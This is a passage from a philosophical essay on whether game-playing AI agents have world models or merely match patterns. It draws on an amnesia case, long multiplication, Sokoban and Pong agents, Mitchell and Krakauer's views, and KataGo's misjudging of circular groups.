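Speed of learning is a doubtful test of what an agent already knows. In 1999, Edmond Teng and Larry Squire described a man with severe amnesia who could still work out routes around the area where he had grown up, but had learned nothing about the neighbourhood he moved to later. He plainly knew his old surroundings. Similarly, a game agent with fixed weights may know its own game well and be unable to learn another. Ying and colleagues test the ability to *acquire* understanding, so a failure would count against an agent only for someone who thinks that understanding must include this ability.

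Ying and colleagues also consider the opposite worry, that a large system might adapt quickly by generalising from patterns in its training, without any structured model of how the environment works. They regard this as an open empirical question, though they cite the theorem about general agents as a reason for scepticism. But the theorem concerns competence in one environment with fixed probabilities, so it implies little about how quickly an agent would learn in a new one. Within those conditions, it also suggests that generalising from patterns and having a world model may not be alternatives, because if generalising from patterns made an agent competent enough, its choices would contain a world model.

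### Is "pattern matching" a real alternative?

People who doubt that game agents understand anything often say that the agents only match patterns. In one sense this is true of every neural network, because each unit responds to how well its input fits a set of weights. The objection therefore distinguishes pattern matching from understanding only if it implies something about what the agent will get wrong.

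Long multiplication illustrates the difficulty. A child who has memorised the 81 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 can multiply any two numbers by matching a memorised pattern at each step and combining the results with a rule for carrying. A child who instead memorised every product of two six-digit numbers would need 810 billion entries. Both children use memorised patterns, but only the first can combine a few of them to deal with new cases.

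The Sokoban network is more like the first child, because it extends a box's route by applying the same local rule at every square. This is pattern matching, and the rule also represents what a push does. An agent that steers by the opponent's paddle in Pong also uses a pattern, but that pattern fails as soon as the paddle stops. Many possible agents fall between these two, with patterns that cover more or fewer cases, and in that respect they differ only by degree.

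Some differences are less gradual, such as whether an agent computes a fact once and uses it for many decisions or has a separate rule for each decision. Changing the fact in one place should change every decision that depends on it in the first kind of agent, but only one decision in the second. Block's point applies here because the two agents might score exactly the same in ordinary play, and only an experiment on their processing could tell them apart.

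In *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, with different strengths. People rely on compact concepts and causal models, which work with little data. Large statistical models draw on huge numbers of correlations, which may serve better for problems that require vast knowledge. The paper is about language models, but its description also fits a Go program that beats every professional yet loses a circular group of stones to an amateur.

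On this view, we shouldn't expect one test to work for every system. But we could then interpret any failure as a sign of a different kind of understanding, just as on Dennett's view we could interpret any failure as a sign of a false belief. The idea is informative only if we can say in advance where each kind of understanding will fail. For example, David Wu's conjecture about how KataGo counts liberties predicts that KataGo will misjudge closed loops of stones but not open chains of the same length, whereas the claim that it merely matches patterns predicts neither.
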